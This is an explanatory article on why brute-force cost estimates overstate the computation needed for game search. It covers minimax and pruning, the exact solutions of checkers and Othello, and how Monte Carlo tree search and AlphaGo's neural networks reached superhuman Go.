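# Forecasting when algorithmic advances make intractable search problems tractable

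## What is an intractable search problem?

A search problem is the task of finding a good or correct option among a very large number of candidates, such as a move in a board game, a proof of a theorem, or a short route through many cities. Computer scientists call a search problem intractable when finding the answer would take more computation than anyone can supply. The crudest method is brute force, which examines every candidate without judging which ones are promising. People often argue that a problem is hopeless by calculating how long brute force would take.

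Go is the best-documented case in which that argument led to the wrong conclusion. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Figures in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) imply roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves, more than any computer could ever play through. Yet in March 2016 AlphaGo, a program that these researchers had built at Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Neither side had a head start, according to *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), Google's own running account of the match. AlphaGo examined only a minuscule share of the possible games, so the count of games, though correct, did not measure how much computation winning required.

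### Game trees and minimax

A game tree shows every way a game can go from the current position. Each branch is a legal move, and each path ends in a finished game (a "leaf"). The branching factor, b, is the average number of legal moves at a position, and the depth, d, is the number of moves from the start of the tree to a leaf. The tree has about bᵈ leaves.

Suppose a game has only two turns. The first player picks A, B or C, and the second player picks one of three replies. The numbers below are the points the first player then wins from the second.

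| First player's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Result if the second player replies well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

Move B holds the biggest prize, 9 points, but the second player would never allow it and would answer with the reply worth 1. A sensible first player therefore looks at the worst that can follow each move and picks the move whose worst result is best. That is A, for 4 points. This procedure is minimax: minimise over the opponent's choices, maximise over one's own. In a longer game the same step repeats, from the finished games back to the starting position. Silver and colleagues write it as a recursion for v\*(s), the value of a position s to the player whose turn it is:

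v\*(s) = the final result, if the game is over at s; otherwise the largest value of −v\*(s′) over all positions s′ that one move can reach.

The minus sign is there because one player's gain is the other's loss.

Minimax does not always need the whole tree to give the right answer. Once the first player knows that A guarantees 4, the reply worth 1 is enough to rule out B, whatever the remaining reply is worth. The first reply to C, worth 3, rules out C as well. Reading the table from left to right, the player examines only six of the nine leaves and gets the same result. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning.

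Exhaustive search becomes intractable because the number of leaves grows exponentially with the number of turns. With three moves per turn, a game of 20 turns has about 3.5 billion leaves, which a machine checking a billion a second would finish in under four seconds. At 40 turns, the same machine would need almost 400 years. Hardware a thousand times faster would extend the search by only about six turns in this game, and by barely one in Go, which has about 250 legal moves per position.

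### Two senses of "intractable"

People use the word for two different things, and it is easy to slide from one to the other without noticing.

In the growth sense, intractability is a property of a whole family of problems, such as Go on an n-by-n board for every n, or the shortest tour of n cities, and it depends on how computing time grows with n. If the time grows like n², doubling n from 10 to 20 multiplies it by four. If it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ, the same doubling multiplies it by about a thousand. Mathematicians have proved that some families require exponential time, including Go, chess and checkers on boards of unlimited size, under certain versions of the rules. For many other families, this is only a well-supported conjecture. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose answers are fast to check, where "fast" means that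 the time grows no quicker than some fixed power of n. The shortest tour is NP-hard. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved that the shortest tour lacks one.

In the budget sense, a problem is intractable when solving one particular instance, such as a given board or set of cities, takes more computation than anyone can currently supply. Ordinary 19-by-19 Go is a single instance. Strictly speaking, a theorem about n-by-n Go cannot give the number of operations needed for the 19-by-19 game, because a fixed board has finitely many positions and a table listing the best move for each would, in principle, answer every question at once. The table is impractical only because its size far exceeds any available computing budget.

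A problem can become tractable in the budget sense while remaining intractable in the growth sense, as checkers did. Mathematicians have known since 1984 that checkers on an n-by-n board requires exponential time. In 1989 a group of researchers set out to compute the result of the ordinary 8-by-8 game under perfect play. They gave up in 1996 because the problem was still too hard, started again in 2001 on better computers, and announced in 2007 that the game is a draw. One component, a table giving the result of every position with eight or fewer pieces, took seven years to compute the first time and a month in 2001. Pruning accounted for much of the rest of the improvement. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but the researchers estimated that their forward search covered only roughly 10¹⁴, in addition to a table of about 4 × 10¹³ endgame positions.

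A hardness proof is poor evidence about when a particular instance will be solved. It is better evidence about whether the method that solves it will work on larger instances. With exponential growth, a method that barely solves one board size may make almost no progress on a board twice as wide.

### Exact solutions and strong play

The checkers result is an exact solution, meaning a proven best answer. For a game, this is the proven result under perfect play. Strong play only has to beat given opponents and need not be proven best. Much of the confusion about Go comes from assuming that strong play requires as much computation as an exact solution.

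*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) describes three grades of exact solution for games. A game is "ultra-weakly solved" when mathematicians know the result of perfect play from the starting position but have no strategy for achieving it. It is "weakly solved", as checkers is, when they also have a strategy that achieves that result from the start with reasonable computing resources. It is "strongly solved" when they know the result for every position that can arise.

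Takizawa studied Othello, a game of flipping discs on an 8-by-8 board, with around 10²⁸ possible positions and 10⁵⁸ possible games. He announced that he had weakly solved it as a draw. He used an existing Othello program, Edax, to estimate who was ahead, and from those estimates chose a set of positions with 36 empty squares that would be enough to settle the game if the estimates were correct. A modified Edax then solved those positions outright on a supercomputer. Where an estimate proved wrong, he replaced it with the true value and recomputed which further positions needed solving, until none remained. The proof therefore does not depend on the estimates being right, because he used them only to choose which positions to solve. He reports that he needed far fewer positions than earlier research had predicted.

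In both checkers and Othello, programs surpassed humans well before the game was solved. By 1996 the best checkers program was much stronger than any human, eleven years before the proof. Othello programs were also superhuman well before that game was solved in 2023. Takizawa notes that the superhuman programs for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) do not solve those games either. So machines can go from having no hope of winning a game to winning it routinely, while its exact solution remains as far off as before.

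The fourth game between AlphaGo and Lee illustrates the gap between playing Go well and solving it. Lee, playing White, won, and Google reports that commentators pointed to a brilliant 78th move by Lee and a mistake by AlphaGo in reply. In the exact sense, a mistake is a move that turns a won position into a lost one. White received 7.5 points for moving second, and the half point rules out a draw, so one colour must win under perfect play, but nobody has proved which. If it is White, then AlphaGo, as Black, began from a lost position, and its reply could have thrown away a win only if Lee had already made an error that gave it one. Nobody has proved that he did. The commentators' "mistake" has a different but valid meaning, which is a move that strong players think made winning harder against a strong opponent.

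Strong play is always relative to other players. After the match, Lee said AlphaGo was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans" (Janjevic, 2016, *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*). This could not be said of a program that had solved Go exactly, because no player can improve on optimal play.

### Measuring strength: Elo, ranks and stones

Since strong play is relative, its measures are too. The commonest is Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players gives their expected score against each other. If the stronger player's rating is D points higher, the usual formula is

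expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A draw counts as half a win, so where draws are impossible the expected score is simply the probability of winning. For a lead of 230 points, D/400 is 0.575, 10 to the power of −0.575 is about 0.27, and 1/1.27 is about 0.79. The stronger player should win 79% of games. Silver and colleagues give the same figure and equate 230 points with roughly one amateur rank on KGS, an online Go server. (Their methods section prints the formula with e where the 10 should be, which would give 64%.)

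Go has its own, older ranking system. Beginners start at about 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu as they improve. They then move to the amateur dan grades, which count up from 1 to 7. Professionals have a separate dan scale from 1 to 9. AlphaGo received an honorary 9-dan title after beating Lee.

Each step in amateur rank corresponds to about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before the stronger player's first move. A 3-dan amateur who gives a 1-dan two stones should win about half the time. Professional ranks are much closer together, perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone apart.

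When one side wins nearly every game, handicaps help measure how far ahead it is. AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 even games against other Go programs, so Silver and colleagues gave the opponents a four-stone handicap. AlphaGo still won 77% of its handicap games against Crazy Stone, one of the strongest commercial programs.

Elo ratings are comparable only within the pool of players whose games produced them, so converting between these scales requires care. The European Go Federation spaces its amateur ranks 100 points apart, while the KGS Go server spaces them about 230 apart. A 1,000-point gain is therefore ten ranks on the first scale but a little over four on the second, and neither scale measures how far a player is from perfect play.

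### Counting computation

Programs became strong at Go by using neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, programmers feed it an example, compare its output with the output they wanted, shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat many millions of times. A Go network takes in a board position and returns either a probability for each possible move or a single estimate of who will win. The training examples can come from human games or from self-play, in which the program plays against itself or earlier versions of itself and learns from who won. With self-play, the supply of games no longer depends on people.

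The unit for counting this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers stored with a movable decimal point. FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. Training compute is the computation used to make a system, and inference compute is the computation used each time someone runs it.

AlphaGo's developers trained it once, while it has to search again at every move, but the training took far more computation than any single search. Silver and colleagues trained its networks on 50 graphics processors, chips that do many calculations in parallel. One network took about three weeks to learn from human games and another day of self-play, and a second network took a week, for a total of about 1,450 processor-days. In the tournament against other programs, the single-machine version had eight graphics processors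 and five seconds per move, or 40 processor-seconds. If the chips were comparable, training took as much computation as about three million moves.

Algorithmic progress means that reaching a fixed level of performance takes less computation. Hardware progress means that a fixed sum of money buys more computation. Either can make an instance feasible to solve, as can more spending, but none of these changes the number of possible games.

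## What does a brute-force cost estimate measure?

The usual way of estimating how much computation brute force needs comes from Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Shannon started from data on master games, in which a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities. He took a game to last 40 such pairs, which gives 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, lines of play. He wrote that a machine calculating one line every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

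Shannon's figure of "over 10⁹⁰" years is true but low by a factor of more than 10¹⁶, since 10¹²⁰ microseconds is about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years. The difference doesn't change the conclusion, and neither does better hardware. Hsu's lecture slides, *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (2025), repeat the calculation for modern machines. Processors at least a thousand times faster, with up to 100,000 cores working together, give a speed-up of about 10⁸, which still leaves about 10⁹⁸ years.

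Shannon also considered a second method, a "dictionary" that lists the correct move for every position. He estimated its size by counting the ways to arrange all 32 pieces on 64 squares, got roughly 10⁴³, and dismissed the method as equally impractical.

Shannon used this estimate to argue that chess programs should not aim for perfect play. He thought computers could still play quite well by a different method, and most of his paper describes a program that looks a few moves ahead and then scores the resulting positions with a rough formula. The formula gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for things like weak pawns.

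### Go's two big numbers

Brute-force estimates for Go usually start from about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 turns per game, which give 250¹⁵⁰, or about 10³⁶⁰, lines of play. A machine that examined 10¹⁸ positions a second would need about 10³⁴² seconds, or 10³³⁴ years, compared with the universe's age of about 10¹⁰ years. That speed is generous, because the fastest supercomputers perform only a few times that many arithmetic operations per second, and examining one position takes many operations.

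The exponent is uncertain because it depends on the assumed game length. By one count, professional games average 211 turns, and using 211 instead of 150 raises the total to about 10⁵⁰⁶. This difference should not change anyone's view of whether brute force is feasible.

The number of legal positions is far smaller. Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, which gives 3³⁶¹, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷², ways to fill the board. Most of these break the rules, because every connected group of stones must touch at least one empty point. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) computed the exact number of legal positions in *Combinatorics of Go*. It is about 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰, or 1.2% of the total.

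Go's game tree (about 10³⁶⁰) is so much larger than its number of positions (about 10¹⁷⁰) mostly because the tree counts a position again for every route by which players can reach it. Take a position with 75 black and 75 white stones and no captures. Black could have played those stones in any of 75! orders (75 × 74 × 73 and so on), which is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰⁹, and so could White. Up to 6 × 10²¹⁸ games therefore end in that one position. There are about 10¹⁴⁹ ways to put 75 stones of each colour on the board. Multiplying the two numbers gives about 10³⁶⁸, close to the 10³⁶⁰ that comes from multiplying together the number of moves available at each turn.

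A 2-by-2 Go board has only 57 legal positions, but Tromp and Farnebäck count 386,356,909,593 different games on it.

(Strictly, 10³⁶⁰ is a count of games of ordinary length. Captures clear space for new stones, so a legal game can go on almost indefinitely, provided that no position of the whole board ever recurs. For all legal games on the full board, Tromp and Farnebäck prove an upper bound that works out to a number with about 5 × 10¹⁷⁰ digits.)

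### How pruning and memory save work

At its best, alpha-beta pruning reduces bᵈ leaves to about b^(d/2), the square root. This is because a proof that Black can force a win must cover every White move but needs only one good Black reply to each, so the tree does not branch on half of the turns.

For Go, pruning reduces the search from 10³⁶⁰ positions to about 250⁷⁵, or 10¹⁸⁰. Even after this reduction by a factor of 10¹⁸⁰, the search is still impractical, since it would take about 10¹⁵⁴ years at 10¹⁸ positions a second.

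Even that much pruning requires the program to try the best move first at every position. In the nine-leaf example of the previous section, the first player examined six leaves, but five would have been enough if the reply worth 1 had come first after move B. The best move isn't known in advance, so the program guesses it from a rough score or a record of which moves have worked well elsewhere in the tree. A wrong guess slows the search but never makes the proof wrong, so a lot of effort goes into guessing well, even in programs built for exact solutions.

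A program can avoid repeated work by storing the result of each position it has finished in a transposition table, then looking it up when it reaches the same position by another route. With a table that could hold every result, the work would depend on the number of positions rather than the number of games. For Go, this lowers the upper bound from 10³⁶⁰ to about 10¹⁷⁰, which is lower than pruning alone can achieve. But the table would need up to 10¹⁷⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Real programs keep as many entries as fit and discard the rest. They also treat rotated and mirrored positions as the same, which saves a factor of nearly 8 on a square board.

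In Go, reusing a stored result can also be a mistake. Positional superko, the rule against recreating an earlier position of the whole board, makes the legality of a move depend on the history of the game. A capture that wins after one sequence of moves may be illegal after another that leaves the same stones on the board. Most work on small boards avoided the problem by using a simpler rule, basic ko, with special conventions for repeated positions. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) reports that an early solver took 3.3 seconds to solve the 4-by-4 board with basic ko and 1.1 hours with a form of superko.

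Kharma and Schintke's solution is a theorem that, in essence, a stored proof that one player wins remains valid after a different history unless the winner would have to create a board that has already appeared in that history. The proof still holds if the loser's moves would repeat an old board, because the loser then has fewer options. A program can check the condition quickly without going through the proof again. Kharma and Schintke found that this cut the search by a factor of about 6,000, compared with reusing a result only when the histories were equivalent. Their program solves 5-by-5 Go in 16 minutes on six processor threads, while the previous best under the same rule took 5.25 hours with six processes.

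### Checking the estimates against solved games

Once researchers have solved a game, they can compare roughly how much work the proof took with the size of the game. The checkers figures come from *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007), and the Othello figures come from Takizawa. The search counts for Go come from *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards* (van der Werf and Winands, 2009), which used basic ko.

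| Game | Possible positions | Positions examined | Share examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, 4-by-4 | 2.4 × 10⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁶ | 1 in 16 |
| Go, 5-by-5 | 4.1 × 10¹¹ | 6.0 × 10⁸ | 1 in 700 |
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1 in 3.6 million |
| Othello | about 10²⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1 in 7 billion |

(The search counts include repeat visits to the same position, so the true shares are smaller still. The checkers figure adds the forward search to the table of endgames.)

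Even proving a game's outcome under perfect play takes far less computation than the size of the game suggests. Proofs for larger games had to examine a smaller share of the possible positions.

Schaeffer and colleagues also estimated what cruder methods would have required. Storing a result for every position would have taken 5 × 10²⁰ entries, perhaps 10¹⁸ bytes after excellent compression, which was impractical in 2007. For pure search, they used assumptions they called unreasonably optimistic. They assumed a game of 70 turns with eight choices per turn, except for 23 captures, which they counted as offering no choice because the rules force a player to capture. That gives 8⁴⁷ lines of play. Perfect pruning would reduce this to about 10²¹, which would still take more than a lifetime to compute. The forward search they actually ran covered one ten-millionth of that number.

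The saving came from working from both ends of the game. One program started from finished games and worked backwards until it had the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces. Another searched forwards from the opening and could stop when it reached one of those positions, which happened early because forced captures clear the board quickly. You could not tell from b and d that this would work.

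People confuse the size of a game with the work of solving it, even when reporting that it has been solved. *Solving checkers a great idea* (2007), a news story from the researchers' own university, puts the "volume of calculations" at about 10²⁰, which is actually the number of positions. In the same story, Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the project, says other people told him they had learned from it that "what they thought was big, was not so big."

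Similarly, the square root of Othello's 10⁵⁸ possible games is 10²⁹, but Takizawa needed to search only about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions. At the search speed he reports, that would take a single 3-gigahertz processor core around 1,300 years, an amount of work well within reach of a supercomputer.

Takizawa acknowledges that Othello's status as weakly solved is a little less clear than his paper's title suggests. The definition requires a strategy that runs on reasonable resources. His program takes its moves from a lookup table while more than 36 squares are empty and then uses Edax, which needs a great deal of computation for some of the remaining positions. He describes the result as "just above the criteria". He also concedes that processor or memory faults could have corrupted some results, though he thinks such an error is extremely unlikely to overturn the draw. These caveats don't much affect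 the comparison in the table.

The number of positions in a game does not reliably predict how soon researchers will solve it. Go-Moku, the five-in-a-row game, has about 10¹⁰⁵ positions on a 15-by-15 board, far more than checkers, yet Victor Allis solved it in the 1990s, more than a decade before the checkers proof. In Go-Moku, a player who threatens to complete a row leaves the opponent very few possible replies, so a winning attack can run for many moves with almost no branching. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore separate the size of a game from the difficulty of choosing good moves in it. They say that in every game solved before checkers, either the number of positions was small or good moves were easy to choose.

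Tromp finished counting the Go positions in January 2016. When a member of a computer-Go mailing list asked him how the number relates to the difficulty of solving the game, he replied that the two are "almost, but not quite, entirely unrelated" (Tromp, 2016, *Number of Go positions computed at last*).

### How much of Go is solved

Go has been solved only on small boards. The largest boards with a proven value have 30 points, against 361 on the full board. Van der Werf and Winands solved the 5-by-6 board in 2009, showing that Black wins by 4 points with perfect play. One of the two proofs took 214 billion position visits and four and a half days. Kharma and Schintke have since confirmed that value under superko and added an exact value for 3-by-10, for which the earlier work had only a lower bound. The largest solved square board is still 5-by-5. The University of Alberta has a project to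 solve 6-by-6, which Müller (2024), in *Revisiting Coexistence by Seki (雙活) in the Game of Go (圍棋)*, still listed as a goal. He notes that most other work on exact methods for Go stopped for years after Monte Carlo tree search and then AlphaGo appeared.

A solution applies to one exact set of rules and may not hold after a change that most players would hardly notice. Under the simpler ko rule, Black wins all 28 points of the 4-by-7 Go board. Kharma and Schintke found that the margin is only 12 under positional superko, because a move in the original winning line no longer works.

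Humans have claimed more than this. In *7x7 Go is weakly solved*, Aja told the same mailing list that a professional player claimed to have solved the 7-by-7 board. Erik van der Werf replied that strong players had made such claims since 1989, but that these were never really strict proofs. He had reason to be wary, because he and Winands had found several errors in published human solutions for smaller boards.

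### What the estimate leaves out

A brute-force estimate measures the computation needed to find an exact solution by examining every line of play. It is fine for that purpose, but people go wrong when they use it to estimate how much computation the task needs, because that depends on several things that the branching factor b and the depth d don't measure.

Regularity in a problem can make it solvable without the search that a brute-force estimate counts. Shannon mentions Nim, in which players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. The winner can be found by writing the pile sizes in binary, lined up as if for addition. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise that player can force a win. For piles of 3, 5 and 6, the rows are 011, 101 and 110, and each column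 has two ones, so the player about to move will lose. With a hundred piles of a hundred matches, no computer could list the possible games, but the rule would still give the answer almost instantly.

Chess and Go have no such known formula, but partial regularities can be nearly as useful, as Tromp and Farnebäck's count shows. By listing positions one at a time, enthusiasts had got as far as the 4-by-5 board, and 6-by-6 would have taken over 10,000 times as long as 5-by-5. The better method builds the board point by point and keeps track only of the edge of the finished part: the colours along it, which stones there already touch an empty point, and which of the others are connected. Nothing behind the edge can affect the rest of the board, so the program counts all partial boards with the same edge together. On the full board there are at most about 363 billion kinds of edge at any step.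 That much data can be stored, so the program can count the roughly 10¹⁷⁰ positions exactly without examining each one.

Connect Four, the game of dropping discs into a 7-by-6 grid, is a more recent case, with about 4.5 × 10¹² positions. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) describes a solution for every position using binary decision diagrams, which are charts of yes-or-no questions that represent a huge set of positions compactly by sharing what they have in common. Researchers had believed that the method's exponential demand for computing resources ruled it out for a board this size, but it needed only moderate hardware.

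Sometimes a proof requires no search. According to *Quixo Is Solved* (2020), John Nash proved that the first player wins at Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could steal it, since an extra piece never hurts in Hex. The proof works for every board size but doesn't show how to play. By 2020, nobody had found a winning strategy for the original 11-by-11 board.

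The estimate also leaves out how much error a user can tolerate. Shannon chose chess partly because he wanted to tackle problems whose solutions vary in quality "from the best down to the worst". His example was a machine for designing electrical filters, which would be useful even if its designs were not always the best possible. Similarly, a delivery company can accept a route slightly longer than the shortest one.

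An exact solution takes a lot of computation because a proof has to cover positions that any sensible player would ignore. Takizawa found that much of his computation went on positions where one side already appeared clearly ahead. He could not skip them, because even a lopsided estimate does not prove that one side wins. A program designed only to play well can skip nearly all of them and will seldom play worse as a result.

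In 7-by-7 Go, finding the answer may take far less computation than proving it. KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself. In *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size*, its author, who posts as lightvector, uses it to estimate the result of perfect play on small boards. The estimate for 7-by-7 under Chinese rules is a 9-point win for Black. KataGo is "pretty sure" of this, lightvector reports, "although formal proof is vastly beyond reach". If the estimate is right, a home computer can find the correct result even though nobody has the computing power to prove it.

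The figure of 10³⁶⁰ would be the same for a Go program that had to beat a beginner as for one that had to beat Lee Sedol. Shannon describes a chess game between two perfect players, who look at the pieces for a moment before one resigns or they agree to a draw. To win, an imperfect player only has to make fewer or smaller mistakes than the opponent.

Shannon also found an early version of this confusion in Edgar Allan Poe's essay about a famous chess-playing "automaton" of Poe's time. Poe argued that a human must be hiding inside because the machine sometimes lost. He was right that a human was inside, but he had assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to build as one that wins occasionally. Shannon called the inference "a clear 'non sequitur'".

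In *Solving the Game of Checkers*, Schaeffer and Lake (1996) distinguish three senses of "solved". Checkers was "publicly" solved in 1962, when a program beat a self-proclaimed master and people exaggerated the win as they retold it. It was "practically" solved once their program Chinook was the best player in the world. It would be "provably" solved only when someone had dealt with every position, which they thought might happen in the near future. A brute-force estimate is about solving a game provably, whereas most people who ask whether a computer can master a game mean solving it practically.

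### In defence of the estimate

The estimate is still right that no hardware will ever play Go by exhaustive search. Even with perfect pruning, the search would have to cover 10¹⁸⁰ positions. If every atom in the observable universe were a computer that had examined 10¹⁸ positions a second since the Big Bang, together they would have covered only about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ by now.

An exact solution can take much less work than the brute-force estimate, as it did for checkers and Othello, but a similar reduction would not be enough for Go. Solving checkers took about 10¹⁴ positions out of 10²¹, and Othello about 10¹⁸ out of 10²⁸, so the exponent fell by about a third in both games. Two games are weak evidence for a general pattern, but if the same proportion held for Go, a proof would take around 10¹¹³ positions, or 10⁸⁸ years at 10¹⁸ positions a second. The full board remains unsolved, and an exact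 solution would have to exploit some regularity in Go that nobody has found.

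## How did learned search reach superhuman Go?

To win without examining most of a game's positions, a program needs a way to tell which ones matter. Chess programmers found one long before Go programmers did. Shannon's 1950 design scores the positions a few moves ahead with a rough formula, and the method that Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) give for a strong chess program is essentially that design with better pruning. An IBM program built this way beat the world chess champion in 1997, and the method also worked for checkers and Othello.

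Go has too many moves for this method to search as far ahead as it does in chess. With a budget of a billion positions and perfect pruning, a program can look nearly 12 turns ahead in chess, which has about 35 legal moves per turn, but only seven or eight turns ahead in Go. Even seven turns would be useful, but the bigger problem was that programs could not tell who was winning in the positions they reached.

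A chess player who is a queen down is usually losing, and a few lines of code can check for that. A Go stone has very little value of its own. Its value depends on whether its group will survive, which may stay unsettled for much of a long game. Programmers never found a quick-to-compute formula that estimated this well. Searching deeper doesn't make up for a bad formula, because the program then chooses moves that lead to positions the formula wrongly rates as good.

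### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search scores a position by playing the game out from it many times, with random moves for both sides, and counting how often each side wins. It needs no scoring formula. In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, random games after move A end in a win 73% of the time and random games after move B only 54%, so A looks better. Scoring is easy at the end of a game because the rules settle who won. Martin Müller, one of the developers of the Go program Fuego, told Communications of the ACM that the method worked mainly because it doesn't need to evaluate arbitrary positions in the middle of a game.

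The side with the better position in Go tends to win even when both sides play at random, so a program can judge a position by averaging the results of many random games. This average can mislead when a move has exactly one good reply. An opponent picking at random from 250 moves will almost never find it, so the move looks much safer than it is. Programs can reduce this error by storing the first moves of each random game in a tree and steering later games towards the replies that have worked best for the side whose turn it is. According to Silver and colleagues, averaging random games without a tree produced weak amateur play, while programs with a tree and some learned knowledge of good moves reached strong amateur level.

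Rémi Coulom introduced the method in 2006. In the same year, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a rule for deciding which moves deserve more attention. The program repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. Selection: start at the current position and follow the stored tree downwards, using the rule to choose each move, until the path leaves the tree.
2. Expansion: add the new position to the tree.
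3. Simulation: play random moves for both sides until the game ends.
4. Backpropagation: update the record of wins and losses for every move on the path, then throw the random moves away.

One pass through these steps is usually called a simulation. In the selection step, the program picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c·√(ln N / n).

Here Q is the share of simulations through that move that the player choosing it has won, n is the number of those simulations, N is the number of simulations through the current position, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The second term is a bonus for moves that the program has rarely tried. Suppose that c is 1 and that the program has run 100 simulations on three moves:

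| Move | Simulations (n) | Wins | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The program simulates C next. C has the worst record, but ten games are too few to rule it out. If C then loses four times in a row, its total falls to 0.86 and the program switches to B.

When the search ends, the standard choice is the move with the most wins, not the one with the highest winning percentage. Schaeffer and colleagues compare a move that has won 7 games out of 10 with one that has won 65,000 out of 100,000. The second is safer, even though its winning percentage is lower.

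Because ln N keeps growing, the program never permanently stops exploring a move, and with unlimited simulations it would converge on perfect play. This guarantee has little practical value in Go, because achieving it would require something like the brute-force search that the method was meant to avoid.

The method improved Go programs quickly. In August 2009 Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, in a game without a handicap on a 9-by-9 board. Crazy Stone later beat a top professional on the full board with a four-stone handicap in its favor. Schaeffer and colleagues took that win as the level of a very strong amateur, and they reported that progress had slowed by 2014.

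The size of the full board was still a problem. The rule gives an untried move an infinite bonus, so the program has to try every legal move once before it can compare them. With 250 moves, that takes 250 simulations, and trying every reply to every move takes another 62,500. Programmers partly solved this by adding knowledge about Go. They stored small patterns of stones that suggest a natural reply. They also gave credit to every point where the winner of a random game had played, so that one simulation provided evidence about many moves. Müller said programs were still weak in local fights, where a single exact sequence may decide whether a large group survives.

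### AlphaGo's two networks

AlphaGo kept the tree search but guided it much better, using a policy network to decide which moves to consider and a value network to estimate who was winning.

Silver and colleagues trained the policy network on 30 million positions from games between people on the KGS server, adjusting it to raise the probability it gave to the move the human had chosen. On positions it had not seen in training, its first choice matched the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier result from another group. The network needed 3 milliseconds per position, which is slow for playing out whole games, so they also trained a much simpler model to choose moves in the simulation step. This model matched the human move only 24% of the time but took 2 microseconds.

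The value network took more work, because it needed examples of positions with known results. The researchers first trained it on human games, but it memorised them, because a single game supplies a couple of hundred nearly identical positions that all have the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. To generate new data, they first had the policy network play against earlier versions of itself, strengthening the moves that led to wins, until it beat the original version in more than 80% of games. Then they had this stronger network play 30 million games against itself and took only one position from each. Trained on these positions, the value network had an error of 0.226 in training and 0.234 on new positions.

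The finished value network could replace a great deal of search. A single evaluation of a position was nearly as accurate as playing the game out from there repeatedly with the strong policy network and averaging the results, and it took 15,000 times less computation.

The policy network reduces the breadth of the tree, and the value network reduces its depth. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that only three moves per turn are worth considering and that the program can judge a position after 20 turns without playing on. The tree then has only about 3.5 billion leaves, and the search visits only the more promising part of it.

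### How the policy network starves most moves

The policy network affects the search through the selection rule. AlphaGo and its successors choose the move with the highest value of

Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n),

where P, the prior, is the probability that the network gave the move before any search. Q is now an average evaluation, running from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

Take a position with 250 legal moves in which the network gives move A a prior of 0.60, B 0.25 and C 0.10. The other 247 moves share the remaining 0.05, or about 0.0002 each. Suppose that c is 1 and that every move turns out to lead to an even game, so that Q is always 0. After 1,600 simulations, √N is 40 and the position looks like this:

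| Move | Prior (P) | Simulations (n) | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1,011 | 0.024 |
| B | 0.25 | 421 | 0.024 |
| C | 0.10 | 168 | 0.024 |
| Each of the other 247 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.008 |

The program has used all its simulations on three moves. It would need about 4,700 simulations before it tried any others. The older rule would have given equally good moves six or seven simulations each, and the program would have learned almost nothing about any of them.

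The search can still try a move with a low prior. If it finds that A, B and C are all slightly bad, with a Q of −0.1 each, their totals drop to about −0.08. In AlphaGo Zero, the program's successor, an untried move starts with a Q of 0, so its total of 0.008 is now higher and the search begins to try other moves. The search may still miss a good move with a tiny prior if the favoured moves seem fine, because nothing then prompts it to look elsewhere.

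### What each part of AlphaGo contributed

AlphaGo scored each new position in the search tree by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout by the simple move-picker. When Silver and colleagues removed the playouts, AlphaGo was still stronger than every other Go program. The version that used both methods won at least 95% of its games against the versions that used only one. The researchers suggest that the two methods make up for each other's weaknesses, because the value network approximates the outcome of strong play, while the playouts give an exact score for games between weaker players.

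In the most surprising test, the stronger policy network played without search, choosing each move with a single pass through the network. It won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network of this kind, which other researchers had trained only on human games, had won 11% against Pachi.

Inside the search, however, the policy network trained on human games worked better than the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues think this is because people choose from a variety of promising moves, which is useful in a search, while self-play had trained the other network to concentrate on a single best move.

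In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. The version that beat Lee Sedol five months later had larger networks. Its developers had also trained the value network on games that AlphaGo played using search, and had repeated this process several times.

### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

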